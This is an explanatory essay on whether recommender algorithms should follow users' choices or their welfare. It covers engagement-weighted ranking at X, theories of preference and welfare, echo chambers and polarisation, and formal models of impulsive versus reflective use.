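# Should recommender algorithms follow what users want or what is good for them? Engagement ranking, welfare and the echo-chamber critique

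## What does a recommender optimise, and what could "what users want" mean?

A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or articles, for a particular user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, and a recommender, unlike a search engine, selects from it without a query. It relies mostly on records of people's past clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. This behaviour is usually called engagement, and most large platforms now rank items by how much engagement they expect each one to attract.

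Early social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first. When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking, some users objected loudly. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, report a common complaint that the company did not seem to understand how people used its service.

Critics of engagement ranking argue that people click on things they do not really want, or that do them no good, so a feed built on clicks serves them badly. They also argue that a feed that adapts to people's tastes will surround them with opinions they agree with, and that this divides society. Both arguments depend on what the algorithm computes and on what "want" and "good" mean.

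### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes a typical recommender as a sequence of stages. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks out candidates, scores each one for the particular user, and adjusts the resulting order. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed in several releases since 2023, so its version is easy to follow in detail. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and found an engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use.

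A recommender first gathers candidates, because no platform can examine every item closely for every user. At YouTube this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that X gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, a model converts the user's past engagement into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system also removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

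A second model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. According to the description of its code that X (2026) published in May, the model uses the user's engagement history to estimate a separate probability for each of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying to, reposting and lingering over the post, as well as muting its author and reporting it.

The next step turns these probabilities into one number. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

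score = (weight of action 1 × its predicted probability) + (weight of action 2 × its predicted probability) + … and so on for every action

An invented example with two actions, likes and replies, shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. The model predicts a 10% chance that this user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. Post B is more provocative, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

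| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 |

B goes to the top of the feed with the first set of weights and A with the second, although the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at the point where one reply counts as much as three likes.

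The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, lists the weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. Unwelcome reactions have large negative weights, such as −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will react in that way. X explained this the next day to correct some readers who thought one report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. Even a small chance of a report can still change the ranking. Under the August weights A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.17, but if the model also predicted a one-in-two-thousand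 chance that the viewer would report B, B's score would fall to about 0.05, below A's.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between the probabilities and the weights in the calculation. The probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against later events. The weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth, which can't be derived from data on likes and replies. X has changed these weights more than once. A reply had a weight of 13.5 in 2023, making it worth 27 likes, but was worth only ten likes in August 2026. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the code by a user called Mick, the weights had changed again by December, and a like now counts 0.708.

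Adding the terms up is itself a choice, and it means that enough likes can always make up for missing replies. Li and Gao built a simulation of X's 2023 system from posts about the 2024 US election and tried a different rule, which marks a post down unless its predicted replies and quotes are high enough. Under this rule, posts linking to unreliable websites lost exposure relative to the rest. When they kept the sum and changed only the weights, 74% of the 2,083 combinations they tried shifted exposure towards those posts. Because the users were simulated, the result is better evidence about the arithmetic than about how people would respond.

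Once every candidate has a score, the system sorts them and makes some corrections. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed, to as little as a quarter of their original value, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also moves similar posts apart. Adding variety in this way often serves long-term engagement, since, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out, a repetitive feed may hold attention today but tire people over time.

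Finally, the user's response goes back into the system. A like in the morning becomes part of the history the model uses to make predictions at noon. The platform also trains its models on users' past engagement, so the models learn which posts should do well from behaviour, without anyone writing it down. Earlier rankings determine what people have the chance to react to, and their reactions shape later rankings. Narayanan thinks outsiders can learn little from published code about how this loop works in practice. X's 2025 code release was also incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer traced it backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not included.

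A recommender of this kind therefore maximises expected engagement, with each type of engagement given a weight set by the platform. Whether this gives people what they want depends on what "want" means.

### Four things "what users want" might mean

The psychologist Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, describes a listener who talks about loving classical music but mostly plays Taylor Swift. His stated preference, what he says he wants when asked, is for classical music, while his revealed preference, what an observer would infer from his choices, is for Taylor Swift.

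The listener's reflective preference is whatever he would endorse wanting after thinking about it properly. He may realise that he talked up classical music to impress people and is happy with pop, or that he does want to get to know the classical repertoire and puts on pop out of habit. His remarks and listening history don't settle which conclusion he would reach.

Welfare is how well his life goes for him, and it can differ from all three kinds of preference. Suppose he gives up the pretence, says he wants pop, plays it until two every morning, and still stands by the habit after thinking it over. His stated, revealed and reflective preferences now agree. But he also sleeps badly and is miserable at work, so it still makes sense to ask whether the habit is good for him. Some philosophers would describe the case differently, because they hold that welfare consists in satisfying the right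 sort of preferences. But that is a claim about how preference and welfare are related, so stating it requires both terms.

A preference-tracking recommender ranks items by what it predicts users want, and in practice it nearly always infers this from their engagement. A welfare-directed recommender ranks items by an estimate of what is good for users, which may differ from what they choose.

### How choice came to stand for preference

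The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from purchases, without relying on utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has ranked the first above the second, and if she is consistent, she will not buy the second when she can afford the first. Samuelson could derive much of the theory of demand from conditions like this, using only prices and what people bought. He introduced the phrase "revealed preference" in 1948.

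Inferring what people want from their behaviour is attractive because they don't always act as they say they would. Stafford notes that people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, and that they say they want independent bookshops and then buy online. Someone planning a restaurant therefore has good reason to look at what people order.

Recommender designers came to a similar position for practical reasons. Ekstrand and Willemsen recount that early systems mostly asked people to rate things, a way of collecting stated preferences. Ratings are hard to get because users have to make an effort to give them. Clicks and purchases are recorded without any extra effort, and they predict further clicks and purchases very well. An engineer with experience at Netflix judged that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always". Companies also began to test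 new designs by showing different versions to different groups of users and comparing how active each group was. By 2016, in Ekstrand and Willemsen's account, designers normally ignored what users said when it conflicted with what they did.

Data on users' behaviour, first used because it was convenient, thus came to be treated as evidence of what people want. In a summary of their work published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan write that platforms typically assume that what users do reveals what they want. They think this assumption is often false, especially online.

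Ekstrand and Willemsen are more even-handed about cases where words and behaviour conflict. Sometimes people misjudge their own desires, and a recommender is right to follow their behaviour instead. The listener who was only showing off would be glad of more Taylor Swift. But sometimes people want to change their behaviour, and recommendations based on it strengthen the habit they want to lose. Both kinds of listener leave the same record. Neil Hunt of Netflix raised a version of this problem in a 2014 talk, when he said that his company's main measure, whether people were watching, could not distinguish subscribers who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

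Some kinds of engagement are much weaker evidence of preference than others. Someone who copies a link and sends it to a friend has made a decision, whereas someone who slows down while scrolling past a car crash hardly has. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out this kind of lingering, because ranking by it favours material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The list of predicted actions that X published in 2026 does include lingering.

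### Bubbles, chambers and polarisation

People who debate whether feeds divide society often use the terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" loosely. The activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in a 2011 book to describe the narrowed range of content that an algorithm's personalisation produces. An echo chamber is any setting in which people mostly encounter views like their own, whether because of algorithms, their own choices or their social ties. Someone who follows only fellow party members and reads their posts in chronological order is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble. If a user follows politicians of every party but personalisation hides half of them, that user is in a filter bubble. Cross-cutting exposure, the opposite of both, is seeing content from the other side of a political divide.

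Both terms describe what people see, whereas polarisation concerns what they think and feel. It has two main forms. In ideological polarisation, people's policy views move towards opposite extremes, as when one party's supporters come to want much higher taxes and the other's much lower ones. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing side. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. A voter who gives her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If her rating of the other party falls to 10, the gap grows to 70, though her policy views may not have changed.

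Evidence about what people see in a feed should be judged separately from evidence about how they feel towards the other side. A study may find that a feed shows people fewer posts from the other side without finding that they like that side any less, and hostility can grow among people who see their opponents' posts every day.

### The user's good and society's good

Polarisation also involves the interests of people other than the user. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that recommenders affect content creators and people who never use the platform, as well as users. They warn that attending only to individual well-being may leave society worse off. Being well informed, for instance, may benefit society more than it benefits the user, and the benefit tends to come later than the pleasure of being entertained.

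Suppose the feeds in a town are full of cookery, football and jokes. The residents who use them enjoy them, would choose them again after careful thought, and sleep well. None of them hears that the council is about to sell the reservoir. Each feed is fine on its own, since one more informed resident would hardly have changed the vote. Together, though, the feeds harm everyone in the town, including people with no account. Feeds could do similar damage by amusing each political side with posts that mock the other, until the two can no longer agree on a budget.

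Better knowledge of what each user wants would not solve this problem, and neither would a recommender that aimed at welfare but considered one user at a time. Even if its estimate for each resident were correct, the town would still lose the reservoir. A designer who wants to serve the town as a whole has to add that aim separately, and may then have to show some residents council news they would rather skip.

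## Is following users' choices neutral, and does it serve their welfare?

If we leave aside effects on other people for now, a designer who wants to do right by a user could either try to work out what is good for them or give them more of what they choose. Most recommenders take the second approach, and the case for it is better than critics of engagement ranking tend to acknowledge.

### The case for following choices

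People know things about their own lives that no platform designer knows. A man who watches fishing videos for forty minutes may be wasting his evening, or he may need something quiet after a day beside his father's hospital bed. Unlike the designer, he can tell which. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument for individual liberty in 1859, and it seems just as strong against engineers who would overrule users' choices based on click data.

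Designers also disagree about what is good for people. Some want users to see more poetry, others more prayer or more exercise, and a feed built on one designer's idea of a good life would impose that idea on users who reject it. Following users' choices seems to let the company avoid taking sides.

A more ambitious argument relies on preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. If such a theory is right, a feed that gives people what they want does them good, and there is no further question about whether it serves their welfare.

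An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender raised a measurement problem on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in reply to an article that asked why recommenders were not yet aligned with users' interests. The engineer did not know what the question meant, because nobody had said how to measure such alignment, and without a measure a company can't tell whether a change has helped. In a basic sense, the engineer argued, the system was already aligned, since people would surely rather have Netflix's suggestions than titles picked at random. The engineer also imagined that Netflix served the uplifting documentaries people say they want and more of them then cancelled, and asked whether the company should conclude that their true preference is not to have Netflix.

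Another reader answered that even a comparison with random titles might not favor the recommender. This reader had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations, which led to more viewing than the reader wanted, and suggested as a minimal standard that users should be better off because the recommender exists. That test is more demanding, but it doesn't define "better off", which is what the engineer had wanted somebody to do.

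### Neutral in aim or neutral in effect?

The argument from disagreement works only if following users' choices is neutral on the things people disagree about. The word "recommender" suggests that it is. A post for 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, traces the term to a 1997 special section of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, whose editors presented these systems as tools for finding items of interest. The post argues that describing the systems as recommending, rather than influencing, helped to establish the field and shaped how people judge it.

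But before a service can rank posts by what users choose, someone has to decide what to record. A video service can count films started or films finished, and a viewer who starts six and abandons five seems keen by the first measure but bored by the second. Someone also has to set the weights, and changing those was enough to reverse the order of the two invented posts in the earlier example.

Which recommendations serve a company best also depends on how far ahead it looks. A service that counts minutes watched tonight will favour an episode that ends on a cliffhanger, while one that counts subscriptions a year from now may do better with a film that leaves people satisfied. On a dating site, the company's interests can diverge entirely from its users'. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that someone who meets a perfect match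 is likely to leave the platform, so perfect matches may be worth less to the company than to its users.

Users' choices also depend on what they are offered. Stafford retells a story by Tom Slee about two friends walking in a remote area. One falls down a well, and the other offers to throw down a rope for $1,000,000. The trapped friend pays because they prefer an expensive rope to death, which is little evidence that they like expensive ropes. Similarly, a user who taps the least irritating of five videos has shown only that they prefer it to the other four.

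Users' choices can't settle these questions, because the answers determine what counts as a choice. A fair way to combine everyone's preferences wouldn't settle them either. Stray and colleagues conclude that designers who use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, still have to make consequential value judgements, such as what to put to the vote.

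Companies are also not neutral when they deliberately override their own predictions, though they may have a legitimate business interest in doing so. According to Milano and colleagues, online shops often rank less popular products above ones their own model rates as more relevant to the shopper, because a large catalogue contains many items that hardly ever sell.

Defenders of neutrality can answer by separating aims from effects. A recommender is neutral in aim if its designers did not set out to favour any kind of content or way of life, and neutral in effect if it gives none of them an advantage over the others. The distinction comes from debates over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of the good life. The political philosopher John Rawls thought a state could not achieve neutrality of effect in practice, but he still defended neutrality of aim.

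Recommenders are not neutral in effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* cites multiple studies in which recommenders amplified some genres or groups of creators and overlooked others. A chronological feed is not neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often.

A neutral aim can produce an uneven result. A library that buys whatever its readers request will end up with more thrillers than sonnets, though the librarian may have no opinion of either. But suppose she discovers that the request slips are kept beside the thrillers, so people browsing elsewhere seldom fill one in. If she leaves the slips there, she can no longer defend the collection by saying that readers asked for it, because she knows that the position of the slips affects who asks. She needs another reason, which will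 have to depend on a view of what a library is for.

Designers who have studied their platform's feed can still be neutral between football and opera, in that they hold no view about which is better. But their choice of signals and time horizon decides whether the feed follows a user's impulse at midnight or the same user's plans for the week, so they cannot be neutral between those.

### Three theories of welfare and one evening's viewing

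A defender can concede that following users' preferences isn't neutral and still argue that it is right, because welfare consists in getting what one wants. But philosophers also defend two other main theories of welfare, and the three have different implications for how someone should spend an ordinary evening.

Suppose Nadia has a free hour after work and the recommender can show her one of three things. She would enjoy clips of people restoring old furniture, but would forget them within days. She most wants to watch her football team, which she has followed since she was nine, even though it will probably play badly. A documentary about the partition of India, which drove her grandparents from their home, would be hard to watch but would teach her a lot.

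Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, so they would have the recommender offer the clips. They wouldn't object that she remembers none of them, since a forgotten pleasure was still a pleasure. But the recommender would have to count later effects, such as a miserable morning if the clips keep her up, and compare the hour with other ways she might have spent it, on or off the screen. It would also need to measure how people feel, and clicks are a poor guide to that.

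Many people reject hedonism because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experience we liked, and expected us to refuse. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) criticised a proposal by several prominent economists to aim at making people happy instead of satisfying their preferences. He thought that the notion of happiness was too ambiguous and that the objections to equating it with welfare were too serious.

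On a preference-satisfaction theory, the recommender should show Nadia the match, even if she sits through it in a bad mood. The clips are good for her on evenings when she wants them. Designers who don't want to define a good life have a clear reason to like this theory, because it leaves that question to each person.

But people want some things by mistake. If Nadia wants to see a match only because she misread the fixture list and thinks it is the cup final, it is hard to believe that showing it to her makes her life better. Many defenders of the theory therefore count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the related assumption that people have underlying preferences that do not vary with context, even when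 their choices are muddled. Nadia may prefer clips when tired and documentaries when rested, without having any truer preference between them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies to this objection and four others, including that nobody could reconstruct informed preferences in practice. Even if the defence succeeds, it supports ranking by what Nadia would want if informed, and her clicks are at best evidence of that.

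Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and health, and often pleasure. On this view the documentary would probably come first. The pleasure of the clips would count for something, so an hour of them does no harm, but a year of such evenings would leave little time for most of the other goods on the list. A recommender could in principle combine these goods in a weighted score, with knowledge and friendship in place of likes and replies. The designers would again have to choose the weights, this time for Nadia's whole life. Whether a company may do that is a question about paternalism as much as about welfare.

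The theories agree more often than this example suggests. If a misleading thumbnail draws Nadia into a dull video, she gets no pleasure, does not get what she wanted and learns nothing. A designer can remove such videos without first settling what welfare is.

### From clicks to preferences, and from preferences to welfare

Recommender researchers rarely say which theory of welfare they hold, but Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that most rely on one anyway.

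Khosrowi and Beck begin with the usual account of recommenders, in which the system estimates a user's preferences and uses the estimates to recommend good items. They read this account as a justification as well as a description. The justification is consequentialist, meaning that the system is judged by its results, in this case how much it improves users' welfare. Welfare is measured by preference satisfaction, so an outcome ranks higher the better it satisfies the user's preferences.

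Following users' choices can serve their welfare only if those choices carry information about preferences, and if the preferences are "welfare-relevant", meaning that satisfying them makes someone better off. Khosrowi and Beck find that most research in the field has no explicit theory of which preferences qualify and no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Researchers refer vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Khosrowi and Beck therefore doubt that recommenders have any real information about welfare-relevant preferences. Feedback adds to the difficulty, because a recommendation can help produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it.

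Milano and colleagues had already traced the field's methods to neoclassical welfare economics. They thought the standard task of finding the most relevant items for a user was close to revealed preference. But they were more optimistic, arguing that the same framework could deal with the social effects of recommendation if it were widened to include the interests of creators, the platform and society.

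The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists gave each person a single preference ordering and took it to describe what he does, reflect his interests, represent his welfare and summarise what he thinks should be done. Sen wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing self-interest from sympathy and commitment. Sympathetic people feel worse when others suffer, so helping also makes them feel better. People who act from commitment do what they think is right even when it leaves them worse off. Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is indignant,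 but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. The second boy is treating the first boy's hypothetical choice as a sign of what would please him, when it was probably a sign of good manners.

People make many choices of this kind in their feeds. A woman who reads every report from a war because she thinks she ought to know what is happening leaves the same record as someone who likes war reporting. An engagement-based recommender will show both of them more of it, even though each report makes her day worse.

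Sen's critics might hope that more data would sort such cases out, but the arithmetic of choice models shows why it may not. One of the most common models appears in Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a wide-ranging critique of the practice of treating preferences as the basis of human values. In this model, people tend to choose what is worth more to them but make random errors. For a choice between a clip and a documentary it gives:

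chance of choosing the clip = e^(β × value of clip) ÷ (e^(β × value of clip) + e^(β × value of documentary))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing what is best for them.

Suppose a user picks the clip 73% of the time. With β set at 1, the formula implies that the clip is worth one unit more to this user than the documentary. For a second user, the clip is worth one unit less than the documentary, but its lurid thumbnail adds two units of pull unrelated to value. The clip's net advantage is again one unit, so the second user also picks it 73% of the time. More clicks would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they would not show which user values the clip more than the documentary.

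Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is general. Even a rule that favours simpler explanations will not rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. An account of how people go wrong therefore has to come from outside the record of their choices. They suggest treating errors as the result of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. A film that someone chose after ten minutes of browsing would then count for more than one that started automatically.

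They also think it isn't enough to know people's preferences, because a preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't include the reason. On their account, people evaluate the options in several ways, perhaps for humour, beauty or importance, then weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and then decide. The reasons for a choice determine how it carries over to new cases. If Nadia picked the documentary because partition is part of her family's history, it would be a mistake to recommend one about sharks next. Sometimes people have no settled way of weighing two values, so neither option is better for them, but the two aren't equally good either.

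Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference-matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually content to trade one value for another. A playlist for a run seems to fit that description, but a feed that puts a massacre next to a friend's wedding does not. For broader tasks, they think AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Their main example is the general-purpose assistant. If the same idea were applied to a feed, its designers would ask what a good newsagent or radio presenter owes an audience, and use people's preferences as information about how to do that job well. But somebody would have to write the standards, and disagreement about what is good for people was one of the reasons for following their choices.

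### Choices as evidence of welfare

Khosrowi and Beck want researchers from several disciplines to ground recommender systems in a coherent theory of welfare. This would require establishing which preferences bear on a person's good and which signals are evidence of them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) attempts this for trips and outings. Many recommenders suggest whatever similar users have chosen, but two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment very differently. The paper proposes that a recommender should check whether a suggestion is likely to leave the user better off overall and, if that is doubtful, suggest something safer or nothing. An engagement ranking always produces a suggestion, because some post always has the highest score.

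The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks we can often do without a theory of welfare. He and the economist Michael McPherson reject the view that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always about themselves and can rest on false beliefs. But *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) argues that when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are still reliable evidence of what is good for them.

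Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions for treating people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be choosing with their own good in mind. He illustrates how each condition can fail with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is in no state to judge whether dying would be good for her. Or she might drink it knowingly, because it is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people are about to drink the same water.

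Each condition can also fail in a feed, though with less at stake. A user taps a video because its title promises the whole match, but it contains only commentary. The same user is a worse judge at two in the morning than at noon of whether another half-hour is worth it. Someone who spends an evening replying to strangers who are attacking a friend is not doing it for fun. The conditions hold better for slower decisions, such as buying a book after reading three reviews.

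Hausman (2012) writes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where the conditions fail and they are poor evidence of welfare. He also distinguishes preferences from choices, defining a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, taking in everything that matters to them. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) defends his earlier verdict that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". A company therefore can't justify ranking by clicks merely by saying that clicks are evidence; it would have to argue that the conditions hold for the clicks it uses.

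Judging whether these conditions hold requires some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes that people accept whatever their theory of well-being, such as that enjoyment contributes to it and illness diminishes it. Hersch replies that platitudes support other measures just as well, including surveys of how satisfied people are with their lives. If a new ranking makes people scroll for longer but lowers their reported satisfaction, both results are evidence of welfare, and Hausman's account gives no reason to favour the scrolling over the survey. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, similarly objects that nobody has yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are our best evidence of well-being.

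Defenders of engagement ranking can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still ask what the critics would use instead. Few users answer surveys, and those who do may describe the person they would like to be. A designer's list of worthwhile content can't reflect each user's circumstances, such as a recent hospital stay. A recommender has to rank items somehow, and flawed evidence from the behaviour of millions of people may still be better than a committee's guess. Hausman himself, after criticising happiness measures, concluded that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction.

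This is a good argument against ignoring what people choose. It is a much weaker argument for ranking by raw engagement, because the preferences Hausman recommends as a measure are comparisons people have thought through, and a tap on a thumbnail may not express one. The kind of error also matters, because random mismatches between people's clicks and their real interests will largely cancel out over thousands of clicks, but if the clicks all lean towards lurid thumbnails, more data will only reinforce the recommender's error.

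A company can also combine several kinds of evidence and trust some choices more than others. The Netflix engineer pointed out that the company makes its money from subscriptions rather than viewing, and argued that if people pay for what they want, Netflix has a strong incentive to provide it. By Hausman's standards, a renewal is better evidence than a click because the subscriber has had a month to learn what the service is like. Renewals are still far from perfect evidence, since some subscribers have only forgotten to cancel.

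## When does more engagement leave users worse off?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that learns from engagement to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host, who only wants to please, refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or was hoping the bowl would be moved somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

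Critics of social media often blame the companies' motives, since a business that sells advertising profits from attention. Kleinberg and colleagues instead imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do, and work out when it will fail.

### One session, two selves

In their model, a user looks at items one after another, and two selves share control. A reflective self knows what the user wants from the visit. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and it reacts first. Four numbers describe a session:

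- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

The first part of the session lasts as long as the reflective self is interested. It contains at least one item, and after each item the user returns to the starting position with probability q. The expected number of items, L, therefore satisfies L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). The user gains v from each item and gives up W, so this part is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

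Then the interest runs out. If the last item did not hook the impulsive self, the user leaves. If it did, the user looks at one more item, which is now worth nothing to the reflective self, and faces the same risk again. The expected number of extra items, M, is therefore p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Each of them costs W. Adding the two parts together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

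expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means how much better off the reflective self is for having visited. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows how visits tend to go. If the second formula is negative, the user stays away, and both visit length and utility are zero.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.6, so that a wanted item is worth 0.6 more than the alternative.

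| p (impulse) | q (interest) | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (a visit would last 9) | 0 (a visit would give −1) |
| 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

In the first three rows, the only change is that the content becomes more "moreish", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. Sessions grow by 60% while the user's gain shrinks to nothing. If p rises any further, the user quits "cold turkey". An analyst who tracked only session length would see steady improvement and then a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are always longest at the point where utility reaches zero.

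In the last row, the company has instead found material that interests the reflective self for longer. Sessions again last eight items, but the user wanted all eight and is 4.8 better off. A test comparing either eight-item version with the original five-item session would show the same 60% increase in session length. Even a company that wanted its users to be happy would adopt both changes if it took long sessions as a sign of happiness, although only this one makes users better off.

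### When longer sessions are a good sign

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so the table doesn't show that a company should simply avoid it. Suppose that every increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.08 to v. With q still at 0.8, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from five items to six and increases utility from 3 to 4. At a p of 0.75, the session lasts eight items and utility is back to 3. The longest session, about eleven and a half items, again gives the user zero utility. Engagement is a good guide to utility only in the first part of this range, but the data on session length look much the same throughout.

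More engagement can leave users worse off even when impulse plays no part. If p is 0, q is 0.9 and v is only 1.2, the session lasts ten items and is worth 2 in total, while the five-item session in the first row is worth 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that, in their model, when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold interest for longer while offering less value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, ranking by engagement is close to the best a company can do.

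A company that suspects more engagement is leaving its users worse off can look beyond session length. For instance, it could suggest a break during a session. Users who are still interested will carry on, whereas those who are there on impulse get a chance to leave, so it is a bad sign if many users leave at the break. It is also a bad sign if sessions get longer while fewer people visit.

### Is the reflective self always right?

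The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that items do not differ systematically between the start and end of a session, that past use does not make later items more tempting, and that users can accurately judge what a visit will be worth to them. Unlike real recommenders, the one in the model does not adapt to the user during a session. Users also lose interest all at once, although Kleinberg and colleagues show that the model behaves in much the same way when interest fades gradually.

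A more contentious choice is to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones and the impulsive self as only an obstacle to them. Extra items then count as a pure loss even if they make the user laugh, whereas a hedonist would count the laughter as a benefit. The reflective self may also judge badly. A nurse who watches sketches after a night shift and thinks she should have read a novel may be applying a standard she picked up at school, and the sketches may have been just what she needed. Or, like Nadia with her clips and documentaries, she may have no truer preference for the reflective self to express.

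The model's main result still holds under a milder assumption. Suppose each extra item is worth half as much to the user as the same time spent elsewhere. At a p of 0.75, the visit is then worth 1.5 instead of 0, and the user doesn't quit until p passes about 0.86. Longer sessions of this kind still make the user worse off, only more slowly. If the extra items are worth more than the alternative, the user gains by continuing and is mistaken in wanting to stop. The result therefore allows impulsive pleasure some value, as long as the extra items are worth less than what the user would otherwise be doing, which late at night is usually sleeping.

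### Tempting items and rare favourites

The alternative matters even more in *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025), which models what people choose to watch rather than how long they stay. One author once ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. He or she finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

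In this model, each item has some "enrichment", which is whatever the user really wants from it, and some "temptation", which is immediate appeal that adds nothing to its value. People choose the option, on or off the platform, with the highest weighted mix of the two. The numbers below are invented for situations that Anwar and colleagues describe, and they give temptation three times the weight of enrichment.

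| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
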